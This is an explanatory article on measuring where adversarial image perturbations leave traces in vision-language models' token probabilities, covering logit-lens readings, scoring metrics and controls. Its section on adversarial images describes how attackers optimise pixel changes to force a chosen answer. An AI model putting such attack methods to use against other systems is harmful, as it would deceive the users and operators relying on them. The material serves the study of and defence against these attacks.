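# Per-position token likelihood analysis of adversarial inputs to vision-language models

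## How a vision-language model turns an image and a prompt into token probabilities

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes an image as input. It converts the image into a list of vectors, combines them with the words of the user's prompt in one sequence, and extends the sequence with an answer, one piece of text at a time. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read a probability for every entry in its vocabulary at every position in the sequence. Per-position token likelihood analysis compares the probability of one chosen word at each position with and without an attack on the image, to find where the attack had a detectable effect.

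An attacker can slightly alter the pixels in a photograph of a cat so that a VLM describes the animal as a dog. The word "dog" might become likely at the positions that hold the image, at those that hold the prompt, or only once the answer begins. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) use the same pair of animals at the start of *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*. They decoded the image and prompt positions into words for an altered picture aimed at "dog", and most of the words still fitted the cat. We therefore can't assume that a fooled model will have "dog" at the image positions.

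### From pixels to a sequence

Most VLMs in this literature have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with this design that many later studies examine. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces an image through its successor, LLaVA 1.5. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The vision encoder then produces one vector per patch. This encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Inside the encoder, every patch can draw on every other patch, so the vector for a corner of the image may contain information about an object in the middle. Changing a few pixels can therefore affect all 576 vectors.

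The connector gives these vectors the length that the language model expects. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's output and $H_v$ the vectors that enter the language model. Other models also shorten the list. Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese developer Qwen, joins four neighbouring patch vectors and passes them through a small two-layer network, which returns one vector for the four, according to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). For an image of 448 by 448 pixels, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, count 1,024 patches and 256 vectors after merging. (They elsewhere mention 56 visual positions, but the patch arithmetic gives 256.)

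*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the resulting vectors "visual words". They take the place of word vectors in the input and have the same number of dimensions, but the term describes their content less well because they need not match the vector of any actual word.

The language model receives the visual vectors and the prompt vectors as one sequence, then adds each token of its answer to the end. The analysis distinguishes three kinds of position in this sequence. A *visual position* holds a vector from the image, a *user-input position* holds a token of the prompt, and a *generated position* holds a token of the answer. The *last input position* is the final one before the answer starts.

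Some VLMs differ from this design. Flamingo, an earlier model, brings the image in through separate attention layers, so its text sequence has no visual positions to read. Qwen3-VL has visual positions, but it also adds image information in later layers. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a mechanism called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the vectors inside the first three layers of the language model. An altered image therefore enters the language model at several depths, and a reading taken only at the language model's input would miss part of the image information.

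### From a vector to a probability

Language models work with *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. The short caption "A coconut.", which Arokiaraj and colleagues use as an attacker's target, consists of three tokens: "A", "coconut" with the space before it, and the full stop. The model looks up each token's starting vector in a table.

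After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$. The result is one raw score per token, its *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose a vocabulary had only three words, with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "car". The probabilities come to about 87%, 12% and 2%. Now let an altered image raise the logit of "dog" to 6 and leave the others alone. "Dog" goes to 73% and "cat" drops to 27%, though its own logit has not moved. A probability at one position is always a share of a total, and a word can lose probability because a competitor gained. (How best to score a target word across positions, given this, is the matter of the next section.)

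The distribution at position $i$ is the model's prediction for the token at position $i+1$. It is easy to be off by one here, and that error would move a trace from the question into the answer. Papers number these distributions differently, though the rule is the same. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer design behind all these models, uses the position being predicted, while most work on reading out internal vectors uses the position of the vector.

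In this simplified example, the LLaVA 1.5 sequence contains only the cat photograph, the question "What animal is this?" and the answer "A dog.", and each word or punctuation mark is one token.

| Position | What fills it | What its distribution concerns | Scored in answer-only training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–575 | image vectors | the next place, which holds another image vector | no |
| 576 | last image vector | "What" | no |
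| 577–580 | "What animal is this" | the next token of the question | no |
| 581 | "?" (last input position) | "A", the first answer token | yes |
| 582 | "A" | "dog" | yes |
| 583 | "dog" | "." | yes |
| 584 | "." | the marker that ends the answer | yes |

The first answer token depends on the distribution at position 581, the last input position. "Dog" is the second answer token, so it depends on the distribution at position 582. Someone who looked only at position 581 would find "A" near the top and might conclude that the attack had achieved little. Real chat formats add tokens around the question, such as a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the last input position usually holds formatting instead of the user's punctuation.

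### Layers, the causal mask and the logit lens

Between the starting vector and the final one lie the layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each layer adds two things to the vector at a position. Neo and colleagues write the step as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ comes from *attention* and $f_i^l$ from a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position by itself. Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another. Because layers only ever add, the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. A layer can still undo what an earlier one did, by adding its negative.

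Each position in the language model can attend only to itself and the positions before it. The *causal mask* sets position $i$'s attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

Because of the mask, nothing from the image can reach the text before it, such as a system message, so the distributions there are exactly the same for the altered photograph as for the original. If the image comes before the question, the readings at the visual positions are the same whatever the user asks. Liu and colleagues put the image before or after the first question at random when they trained LLaVA. Yang and colleagues assume the image comes first, and the table above uses the same order. A study that put the question first would find no trace of the attack at the question's positions, whatever the attack, because the mask keeps the image from affecting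 them.

So far the probabilities have come from the last layer. One can also take the vector at an earlier layer, skip the layers that remain, and apply the unembedding matrix and the softmax straight away. This is the *logit lens*:

$$p_i^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U^{\top} h_i^{l}\right)$$

(This formula leaves out the rescaling that real models apply to the vector just before the unembedding.) The lens gives a probability distribution over tokens for every position at every layer. For the 256 visual positions and 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that makes 7,168 distributions for a single image, each over 152,064 tokens. They can show both the layer and the position at which "dog" becomes likely.

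The lens works because all layers add to the same running sum, so a middle-layer vector is often already in roughly the form that the unembedding matrix takes as input, though nothing guarantees this. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method tends to do best in late layers and that its reliability varies between models. Neo and colleagues nevertheless found that at LLaVA's visual positions, the lens increasingly returns words that fit the image in later layers, although the model was never explicitly trained to do this.

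### Adversarial images

An *adversarial image* is an image that someone has changed within a small bound so that the model's output changes as they wish. In the targeted case, the attacker picks an answer and looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $I$ that makes this answer likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p(\text{target answer} \mid I+\delta,\ \text{prompt}) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_k| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } k$$

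The quantity on the left is the *loss*, which falls as the probability of the target answer rises. Developers train a model by computing the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's weights, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. The attacker then alters the image in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping every pixel within the bound. Yang et al. and Arokiaraj et al. both set $\epsilon$ to 16/255, so no colour value changes by more than about 6% of its range. A person might still notice a change within this bound.

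This basic objective mentions only the answer. It does not ask for "dog" at the visual positions or at the words of the question, and any solution that delivers the answer will do. A trace at the earlier positions, where there is one, is then a by-product of how the attack happens to work. (An attacker can also add those positions to the objective, as Yang and colleagues do in their own method, and then a trace there is no surprise.)

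Computing the loss requires the probability of a fixed answer, which the model might never produce by itself. In *teacher forcing*, the software feeds in the target answer's earlier tokens, regardless of what the model would have chosen, and reads the probability of each next target token. In *free generation*, the model continues from the tokens it has produced, as it does for a user. The two can give very different results. Arokiaraj and colleagues report attacks that reduced the teacher-forced loss for "A coconut." to nearly zero but left the freely generated description almost unchanged.

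Teacher forcing also takes little compute. A single pass over the image, question and target answer gives the distribution at every position in the table, because the causal mask prevents each position from using the tokens it is supposed to predict.

### Which outputs training has shaped

Developers also train VLMs with teacher forcing, and which tokens they score affects how to interpret the results. In LLaVA's training, Liu and colleagues compute the loss only on the tokens of the assistant's answers and the markers that end them. Krojer and colleagues likewise give a loss for their own models that covers only the caption, which comes after the instruction. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) describes this way of training, with a loss on the correct answer, as a common strategy for large VLMs. Because of the one-place shift, the loss uses only the outputs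 from the last input position onwards, as the final column of the table shows.

Training covers the user-input positions better than that column suggests. The language model inside a VLM has usually been trained on a lot of plain text before it is trained on images, and in that text it learned to predict the next token at every position. Some developers also include such text in later training. For example, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL on text-only data and on documents that interleave text and pictures, as well as on questions and answers. So the model has at least been trained to produce the kind of distribution it outputs in the middle of a question.

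At every visual position except the last, the next position holds another image vector, which is not in the vocabulary, so training has no correct token against which to score the output. A word follows the last visual position, but answer-only training does not score the model's prediction of it.

The final vector at a visual position also has no effect on other positions, because attention in the last layer uses vectors from the layer below. It determines only the distribution at its own position, which the model discards when it answers. The answer does depend, through attention, on the lower-layer vectors at visual positions, so training adjusts how the model forms them. But training doesn't require these vectors to decode to "cat" or "dog" when multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

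## Computing the probability of a target token at every position

Training does not define a correct value for "dog" at a visual position, so a single reading from an attacked image means little by itself. It has to be compared with a *clean baseline*, which is the same measurement on the unattacked image with the same prompt. Even unattacked images give odd readings. In examples from *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), their patches decoded to commas, "a" and "in" at layers 26 to 28. Krojer and colleagues also got word fragments and unrelated Chinese tokens from the logit lens, and a higher logit did not always go with a more interpretable word. If an attacker's target caption starts with "A", its first token may therefore score well at the visual positions of an unattacked image.

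### The procedure

1. Choose the prompt, the target token ("dog"), a token for the original content ("cat") and the text of one answer. Keep these, and the chat formatting around them, identical in both runs.
2. Run the model once over the clean image, the prompt and the answer, with teacher forcing.
3. Run it again with the adversarial image at the same resolution, so that every position has a counterpart in the other run.
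4. Take the logits at every position after the last layer. For a reading by depth, apply the logit lens to the earlier layers too.
5. Convert the logits at each position into log-probabilities and keep the one for the target.
6. Subtract the clean log-probability from the adversarial one at each position.
7. Plot the results in sequence order, with the visual, user-input and generated positions marked off.

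The plot is the target's *likelihood profile*, here relative to the clean image. For step 5, with $z_{i,t}$ as the logit of token $t$ at position $i$, the conversion is

$$\ln p_i(t) = z_{i,t} - \ln \sum_{u} e^{z_{i,u}}$$

Arokiaraj and colleagues ran their model in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Logits stored in this format can tie, and a small difference between two runs may be due only to rounding. Doing the final multiplication and the softmax in 32 bits avoids this rounding in the last step, but not in earlier layers.

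Step 1 fixes the answer so that differences in wording don't confound the comparison. If each run continued from its own free answer, "dog" might follow "A" in one and "The animal in the picture is a" in the other, and the difference in its probability would reflect both the image and the preceding words. The prompt can also differ between runs. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used the logit lens to examine whether a VLM that answers wrongly still holds evidence for the right answer. Their prompts listed the possible answers in random order, so they drew the order once per question and stored it to give the original and altered images exactly the same text.

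### Scores

The probability $p_i(t)$ is the most direct score, but it squeezes everything below about 1% into the bottom of a plot. Most attacks start from values far below that. Cross-entropy spreads them out:

$$C_i(t) = -\ln p_i(t)$$

The cross-entropy is zero when the model assigns the target a probability of 1, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 152,064 entries of Qwen2.5-VL's vocabulary would give every token a cross-entropy of 11.93. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) computes the same quantity at visual positions and uses it as a training loss, so that patches showing a cat decode to "cat".

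Rank counts how many tokens beat the target. Veikherman and colleagues define it, in slightly different notation, as

$$r_i(t) = 1 + \left|\{u : z_{i,u} > z_{i,t}\}\right|$$

Rank is easy to read, but it doesn't show the gaps between tokens' probabilities. The token at rank 2 may have a probability of 0.49 or 0.00001, depending on the probability of the top-ranked token.

The effect of the attack is the log-ratio to clean, or *gain* for short:

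$$G_i(t) = \ln \frac{p_i^{\text{adv}}(t)}{p_i^{\text{clean}}(t)} = C_i^{\text{clean}}(t) - C_i^{\text{adv}}(t)$$

A gain of 2.30 means that the target became ten times as likely, but it doesn't show how likely the target is. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million is a gain of 6.91, and the target is still very unlikely. A profile of gains therefore needs the probabilities for the attacked input next to it.

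The margin compares the target with the word for the original content, $o$:

$$M_i = \ln \frac{p_i(t)}{p_i(o)} = z_{i,t} - z_{i,o}$$

The margin between two words' log-probabilities doesn't depend on any third word, because the softmax total cancels. In the three-word vocabulary from the previous section, an attack raised the logit of "dog" from 3 to 6 and left "cat" at 5 and "car" at 1. The margin of "dog" over "cat" rose from −2 to +1, the same 3 points the attack added to the logit. The log-probability of "dog" rose by only 1.82, because "dog" now makes up most of the softmax total.

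Veikherman and colleagues have some evidence that comparing a word with its competitors works better than looking at its probability alone. They trained small classifiers on ranks or probabilities from LLaVA-1.6 to detect whether an object had a given colour. The ROC-AUC was 0.95 using the colour's rank among other colours and 0.79 using the colour word's highest probability. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a true case scores above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The gap was wider for detecting whether an object was present, at 0.90 against 0.53. But the rank method kept one score for each layer, while the probability method kept only the maximum over all layers, so some of the gap may come from the extra information rather than the ranks.

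### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The original picture shows a cat, the attacker wants the model to answer "dog", and the prompt asks for a single word, so the last input position predicts "dog" directly. Under attack, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.05 to 0.04 at one visual position and from 0.70 to 0.10 at the last input position.

| Score | Visual position, clean | Visual position, attacked | Last input position, clean | Last input position, attacked |
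|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(dog) | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy of "dog" | 9.21 | 3.91 | 6.91 | 0.51 |
| Margin of "dog" over "cat" | −6.21 | −0.69 | −6.55 | 1.79 |

The gain is 5.30 at the visual position, where "dog" became 200 times as likely, and 6.40 at the last input position, where it became 600 times as likely. The two gains are similar, but the increase in probability is about thirty times as large at the last input position (0.599) as at the visual position (0.0199).

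The margins show which of the two tokens is more likely at each position, which neither scale does. After the attack, "cat" is still twice as likely as "dog" at the visual position, but "dog" has become more likely than "cat" at the last input position. The gain of 5.30 alone therefore supports the claim that the attack leaves a strong trace in the image, but not that the model now identifies this patch as a dog. The table also does not show whether the visual position caused the change at the last input position. Testing that requires an intervention on the model.

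### What a rank implies about a probability

Papers often report ranks in one place and losses in another, and a simple inequality checks one against the other. If a token has rank $r$, then $r-1$ tokens are more likely than it. Together with the token itself, that makes $r$ tokens with a probability of at least $p$ each. All probabilities add up to 1, so

$$r \cdot p \le 1, \qquad p \le \frac{1}{r}, \qquad C = -\ln p \ge \ln r$$

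In the worked example, "dog" has a probability of 0.02, so it can't rank lower than 50th. A high rank guarantees little about a token's probability, because even the top token can have a tiny probability if the distribution is very flat.

Arokiaraj and colleagues report that after the word "A", the target token "coconut" has a rank of exactly 3,488 for all 200 images, both clean and attacked. A token at that rank has a probability of at most 0.00029 and a cross-entropy of at least 8.16. The caption "A coconut." has three tokens, so its mean loss must be at least 2.72, even if the model is certain of the other two. Yet they describe attacks that brought this mean to nearly zero, and they explain that the average hides the failure on "coconut" behind progress on the other tokens. The average can't hide this failure, because no token's loss can be negative and so offset the loss on "coconut".

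The rank and the near-zero loss must therefore come from different computations, or one of them is wrong. The first-stage loss is computed without a text prompt, so the contexts may differ. I'd be wary of the rank in any case. It is identical for 200 photographs, with and without an attack, as one would expect if the image had no effect on the measurement, for instance because the rank was taken at the wrong position.

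### Words with several tokens or spellings

A word such as "dog" usually has several vocabulary entries, because tokenisers distinguish between versions with and without a preceding space, and with and without a capital. Veikherman and colleagues collect the four variants of each word and use the best rank among them. For probabilities, the natural equivalent is to sum over the variants, since only one of them can be the next token. Scoring a single variant could miss the effect entirely, because a model may put its probability on "Dog" without a space at the start of an answer and on "dog" with a space in mid-sentence.

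The sum can also include synonyms such as "puppy" and "hound", but a broad list can hide the effect. Suppose an analyst adds "animal" in the worked example, with a probability of 0.01 at the visual position in both runs. The sum then goes from 0.0101 to 0.03 between the two runs, and adding the word drops the gain from 5.30 to 1.09. The analyst should finalize the list before anyone looks at the attacked image, and should use an equally broad list for "cat".

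A word that the tokeniser splits into pieces is harder. At generated positions, teacher forcing allows the chain rule. The probability of the first piece times that of the second piece given the first gives the probability of the sequence, and the cross-entropies add up. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, show that this is still not quite the probability of the word. In a tokeniser that marks where words begin, the token "mark" also starts "marker", so its probability includes some that belongs to the longer word. Their correction is

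$$p(\text{word}) = p(\text{pieces}) \cdot \frac{B_{\text{after}}}{B_{\text{before}}}$$

where $B_{\text{after}}$ is the total probability, right after the word, that a new word begins or the text ends, and $B_{\text{before}}$ is the same total right before it. With invented values of 0.60 for the pieces, 0.95 after and 0.98 before, the word comes to 0.58.

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that, without the correction, the probabilities of all possible words need not add up to 1. In its example, "I was a mat", the next token "in" shares probability with "ron", which would turn "mat" into "matron". Part of the surprisal of "mat" is therefore counted toward the next word. When Pimentel and Meister redid two earlier linguistic analyses with the correction, the results changed by small but statistically significant amounts, and the conclusions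 did not change. The correction affects an attack's gain only if the size of the correction differs between the clean and adversarial runs. Applying it takes no additional pass through the model.

The chain rule doesn't work for multi-token words at visual positions, because the next position holds another image vector instead of the word's first token. *CircuitProbe* (2025), a study of video models, instead adds up the probabilities of a word's tokens at each visual position. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki score each token separately and average the losses. For the phrase "a woman in a blue shirt", they keep only "woman", "blue" and "shirt".

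These two methods can give very different results. If a word's two pieces have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001, the sum is 0.0401, while the averaged loss of 6.21 corresponds to a probability of 0.002. The sum is high if any piece is likely, even one like "wave" that fits the sea as well as a microwave, whereas the averaged loss gives a high probability only if every piece is likely. Neither result is the probability of the whole word, and choosing a single-token target avoids the problem.

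### How averages hide sparse effects

A profile may have hundreds of visual positions, and it is tempting to reduce them to one mean. Yang and colleagues, for example, draw a mean line for each region over the individual points in their plot of cross-entropy by position. BLIP-2, one of the models they attack, gives an image 32 visual positions. Suppose that "dog" starts at 0.0001 in all 32, and that an attack lifts one of them to 0.9 and leaves 31 alone. The mean cross-entropy becomes

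$$\frac{31 \times 9.21 + 0.11}{32} = 8.93$$

It was 9.21 before. The drop would be just as small if the probability at all 32 positions had risen by a third, to 0.000133, and few people would call that a trace.

Averaging the probabilities first separates the two cases, with a mean of 0.028 in the sparse case and 0.000133 in the diffuse one. But one position at 0.9 gives almost the same mean as 32 positions at 0.028. The maximum reveals the single strong position but not how many others changed. It also tends to grow with the number of readings, so the clean run needs the same maximum over the same positions. Using the same layers in both runs matters even more. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki read only the last layer, whereas the probability method that Veikherman and colleagues tested against their own takes the maximum over all layers, which for Qwen2.5-VL-7B means 28 readings per position instead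 of one.

Veikherman and colleagues compared the mean, median, minimum and maximum on part of their training images before turning to the test images. They chose the mean for attributes such as colour and the median for objects. Their choice doesn't carry over directly to attacks, because they averaged rank scores between 0 and 1 within an outlined object, and an attack may affect positions outside the object. The safest display shows every position, with any summary drawn on top.

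### Controls

A higher probability for "dog" than in the clean baseline shows that altering the image had an effect, but the effect may not be specific to "dog" or caused by the attacker's optimisation.

Random noise of the same size as the attack tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. An attack often pushes many pixels all the way to the bound, so noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ is weaker on average. Moving each pixel value up or down by the full $\epsilon$ at random gives a fairer comparison. Noise alone can change what the logit lens returns. When Veikherman and colleagues covered the relevant object with increasing noise, the share of LLaVA's original errors in which they could detect evidence for the right answer fell from 86.5% to 10.4%. Their strongest noise was far beyond the bounds usual in attacks, but the result is relevant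 to the margin between "cat" and "dog", which may change because damage to the picture lowers the score for "cat", even if the score for "dog" does not rise.

Comparing "dog" with an unrelated word, such as "spoon", helps show whether the attack favors "dog" specifically. If the attack flattens the distribution at a position, the probabilities of thousands of unlikely words rise together, including that of "dog". If "dog" gained 5.30 and "spoon" gained 5.10, the gain for "dog" would come mostly from flattening. Several unrelated words that are about as likely as "dog" on the clean image make a better comparison than one.

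A second attack with a different target helps separate the effect of the target from the general effects of optimisation. An analyst can make one adversarial image for "dog" and one for "fish" from the same photograph, with the same bound and number of steps, and score both words on both images. If the probability of "dog" rises as much in the "fish" image as in the "dog" image, the rise is not specific to the "dog" attack. Arokiaraj and colleagues chose "coconut" as their target because it is remote from every object category in their photographs, so any appearance of it would be unambiguous. They used only this target and accept that their conclusions may not hold for others.

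Where the attacker's objective already includes "dog" at the visual positions, words that it left out, such as "puppy", are more informative there.

The analysis also needs several prompts and many images, and one cannot replace the other. When the image comes first in the sequence, ten prompts on one photograph give ten readings at the last input position but only one set at the visual positions. The 576 patches are not independent observations, because they come from the same picture and the vision encoder has mixed information between them. Error bars should therefore reflect the variation between images.

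### Access and cost

The full procedure needs the logits for the whole vocabulary at input positions, which in practice requires a model with public weights. The simplest way to get them is to run the model directly and keep its output at every position. Some serving software provides part of this data. vLLM, an open-source program for running such models, can return log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each output token and has a separate setting for the prompt. NVIDIA's serving software can return the raw logits of the input tokens, though not by default, according to its documentation page *Additional Outputs*. Users of these options should check that the result has a row for each visual position as well as for the text.

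For vLLM, an answer in the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* recommends requesting the top few tokens and looking up the target among them, but this fails whenever the target ranks lower. Another answer, in *How to get probs directly*, explains that vLLM computes log-probabilities from the raw logits, before applying temperature and similar sampling settings. The analysis needs log-probabilities computed this way because a sampling temperature would rescale every gain.

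To save storage, the software can process one layer at a time and keep only the log-probabilities and ranks of the target and a few comparison words. For the 256 visual positions of one image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the last layer produces 39 million logits, and all 28 layers produce 1.1 billion, which would take up about 4.4 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers.

Computation is harder to avoid. The unembedding matrix has 3,584 rows and 152,064 columns, so applying it once takes about 545 million multiplications. Applying it after each of the 28 layers takes about 15 billion per position, roughly twice as many as a 7-billion-parameter model needs for the forward pass. Arokiaraj and colleagues recorded layer-by-layer readings for only 50 of the 153 images that resisted the attack, to keep the work manageable.

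Commercial interfaces expose much less. OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities only for output text and for at most the 20 most likely tokens. It does so unreliably, according to users on the company's developer forum. A participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that OpenAI's reasoning models had not offered log-probabilities since o1-preview, and suspected that the company filters the numbers it does return. Log-probabilities were available again in later models with reasoning switched off. In spring 2026, according to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a request for the top 20 worked on gpt-5.4 but failed on gpt-5.4-mini. The user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* got an empty list whenever they also requested output in a fixed data format.

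Such an interface can't provide the visual and user-input parts of the profile, except for the prediction of the first answer token. At generated positions, it can still give a bound on the gain. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.60 under attack and is missing from the top 20 on the clean image, where the twentieth token has a probability of 0.002. The clean probability of "dog" is then at most 0.002, so the gain is at least 5.70.

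## What the probabilities at visual positions mean

Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.02 at one patch of the cat photograph. That probability depends on the direction of the vector at that patch. "Dog" gets a high probability when the vector points more strongly along the "dog" column of the unembedding matrix than along almost any other column. The probability isn't a prediction that the word "dog" comes next, because the model was never trained to predict a word at that position.

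It isn't obvious why this direction should relate to the picture. In text, the layers gradually turn each word's vector into a prediction of the next word, because pretraining optimizes for that. LLaVA's training has no such objective at image patches, and Neo and colleagues call it surprising that the logit lens works on VLMs at all. They tentatively suggest that transformer layers build predictions by raising the scores of related vocabulary items, and that the layers process patch vectors the same way even without being trained to.

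A high score for "dog" can have several causes. The patch may show a dog, or a dog may appear elsewhere in the picture. The patch may resemble a word that "dog" often follows, such as "hot". For a token like "a" or a comma, a high score may reflect only how common the token is in text.

### When the prompt can change a reading

The causal mask keeps a question that follows the image from changing the visual positions, and this holds at every layer. The vectors that enter the language model there come from the vision encoder and the connector, which in most designs receive only pixels. Each layer then computes the vector at position $i$ from the vectors at positions 1 to $i$ in the layer below:

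$$h_i^{l} = F^{l}\left(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1}\right)$$

For a visual position, all of these inputs are image vectors too. If they depend only on the image at one layer, they depend only on the image at the next, and so on up to the last. (A system message before the image also affects them, but in the same way for every question.) Veikherman and colleagues rely on this property when they treat readings from LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL as evidence from the image alone.

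An analyst can also use this property to test the software by running one image with two different questions and comparing the probabilities at the visual positions. Any difference beyond rounding points to an indexing mistake or a model with a different design.

When the image comes before the text and the attention mask is left-to-right, the prompt cannot affect the visual vectors. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe their input this way, yet they motivate their training loss with the worry that attention mixes prompt vectors into the visual vectors, so that patches lose their connection to the image. When they query one picture for "dog" and then for "cat", they get two different maps because each query uses a different column of the unembedding matrix. They attribute the change to the patch vectors, but those are the same both times. Fine-tuning on text answers could still make the patch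 vectors less informative by changing the model's weights, so their loss may be useful for that reason instead.

In some models, the visual vectors already depend on the prompt when they enter the language model. *InstructBLIP* (2023) describes one whose connector, a Q-Former, reads the instruction. The Q-Former has a set of query vectors that collect features from the vision encoder, and the instruction tokens interact with these queries through self-attention. This is meant to extract the features that the task needs. BLIP-2 has the same kind of connector but doesn't give it the instruction, so its visual vectors stay the same from one prompt to another. In both models, a query can draw on the whole picture, so a visual position doesn't correspond to a particular patch.

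According to *PaliGemma* (2024), the model uses full attention over the image and the prompt, without a causal mask, so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task and update their representation. It places 256, 1,024 or 4,096 image tokens before the prompt, depending on the resolution. If the prompt is "Is there a dog here?", the word "dog" may raise the probability of "dog" at the image positions, even in an ordinary photograph of a cat. Attention over the answer is still causal, so a teacher-forced answer that contains "dog" doesn't affect those probabilities.

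Any text before the image can affect the visual positions even under an ordinary causal mask. This includes earlier turns of a conversation and a question the developer places first.

| Design | Example | Can the user's text change the visual positions? | What one clean baseline covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, image first | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL | no | every question about that image |
| Causal mask, text before the image | a question placed first, an earlier turn | yes, through the text before the image | questions with the same preceding text |
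| Connector that reads the prompt | InstructBLIP | yes, before the first layer | one prompt |
| Full attention over image and prompt | PaliGemma | yes, from the first layer on | one prompt |

### Models that predict image tokens

Some models learn to predict the next token in an image. One is Chameleon, which *MoMa* (2024) describes and builds on. A learned tokeniser turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into 1,024 discrete tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, and the model is trained to predict both text and image tokens from the tokens before them.

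At a visual position in such a model, the correct output is the next image token. In the middle of a picture this is never a word, so training pushes the probability of "dog" towards zero whatever the picture shows. The analyst therefore learns very little when an attack raises that probability from one tiny value to another. A more natural measurement is the cross-entropy of the image tokens themselves, for which uniform guessing over the codebook would give 9.01. The tokeniser also changes what an attack can do to the input. If a small change to the pixels leaves all 1,024 tokens as they were, the language model receives the same input as before, and its probabilities don't change.

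The intermediate layers of such a model may still contain vectors that resemble words. But results about LLaVA's patches would have to be tested again on this model, because training shaped the outputs at its visual positions for another purpose.

### How often patches decode to what they show

Neo and colleagues tested the logit lens on LLaVA 1.5 with 170 photographs, each with an object about half as wide and a third as high as the image. In the best layer for each image, the top-ranked token was the object's class name at 23.7% of the object's patches on average. An object of that size covers about 96 of LLaVA's 576 patches, so around 23 of them would decode to its name. The best layer was 25.7 on average, out of 33. For the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, tested on 253 images, the average share of matching patches was only 6.5%.

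Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these percentages, because the method gets 33 attempts and keeps the most successful. Counting only the class name as correct lowers them. In one photograph, patches on a sweater decoded to "swe", "diam" and "cross", which fit the garment and its pattern but would not count. In another, a switch decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. An analyst who tracks only the English word "dog" could similarly miss a dog whose patches decode to other tokens.

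Reading a patch's word as a description of the patch also assumes that information about an object stays at the object's own position. It might not, because the vision encoder lets all patches exchange information. In a separate experiment, Neo and colleagues replaced visual vectors with an average vector before they entered the language model. When they replaced the vectors at an object's patches and the patches immediately around them, about 33 on average, LLaVA 1.5 stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had included it. Replacing 40 random vectors did so in 2%. So on clean images, most of what LLaVA needs to name a small object is at or next to the object's patches. The experiment doesn't test whether the word a patch decodes to matters, because it removes the whole vector.

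Sometimes a patch decodes to a word that doesn't describe what it shows. In a picture of apples, some background patches decoded to numbers, possibly the number of apples. Neo and colleagues replaced the vectors at those patches too. The model's description stayed the same and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens, which suggests they were a by-product of the language model's processing.

Krojer and colleagues covered more models (15) with a looser test. They showed GPT-5 an image with a red box around a patch and its neighbours, together with the top five words for that patch. They counted the patch as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

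By this test, the logit lens made 24% of visual tokens interpretable, averaged over models and layers. Comparing each vector with the table of starting vectors for words gave 32%, and the paper's own method, LatentLens, gave 68%. LatentLens compares a patch vector with the vectors that words have inside a sentence, collected by running about three million short captions through the language model. For example, a patch on a church tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

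The 24% here and the 23.7% for LLaVA measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. Neo and colleagues required the exact class name to rank first at object patches in the best layer. The 24% counts any related word among the top five at random patches, and it includes early layers, where the logit lens works poorly. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues assembled, this share stayed below 25% at the lower layers. The three that used the language model OLMo reached 60 to 80% at layers 24 and 30, but some of the others stayed low throughout, and one based on Llama 3 averaged 7%.

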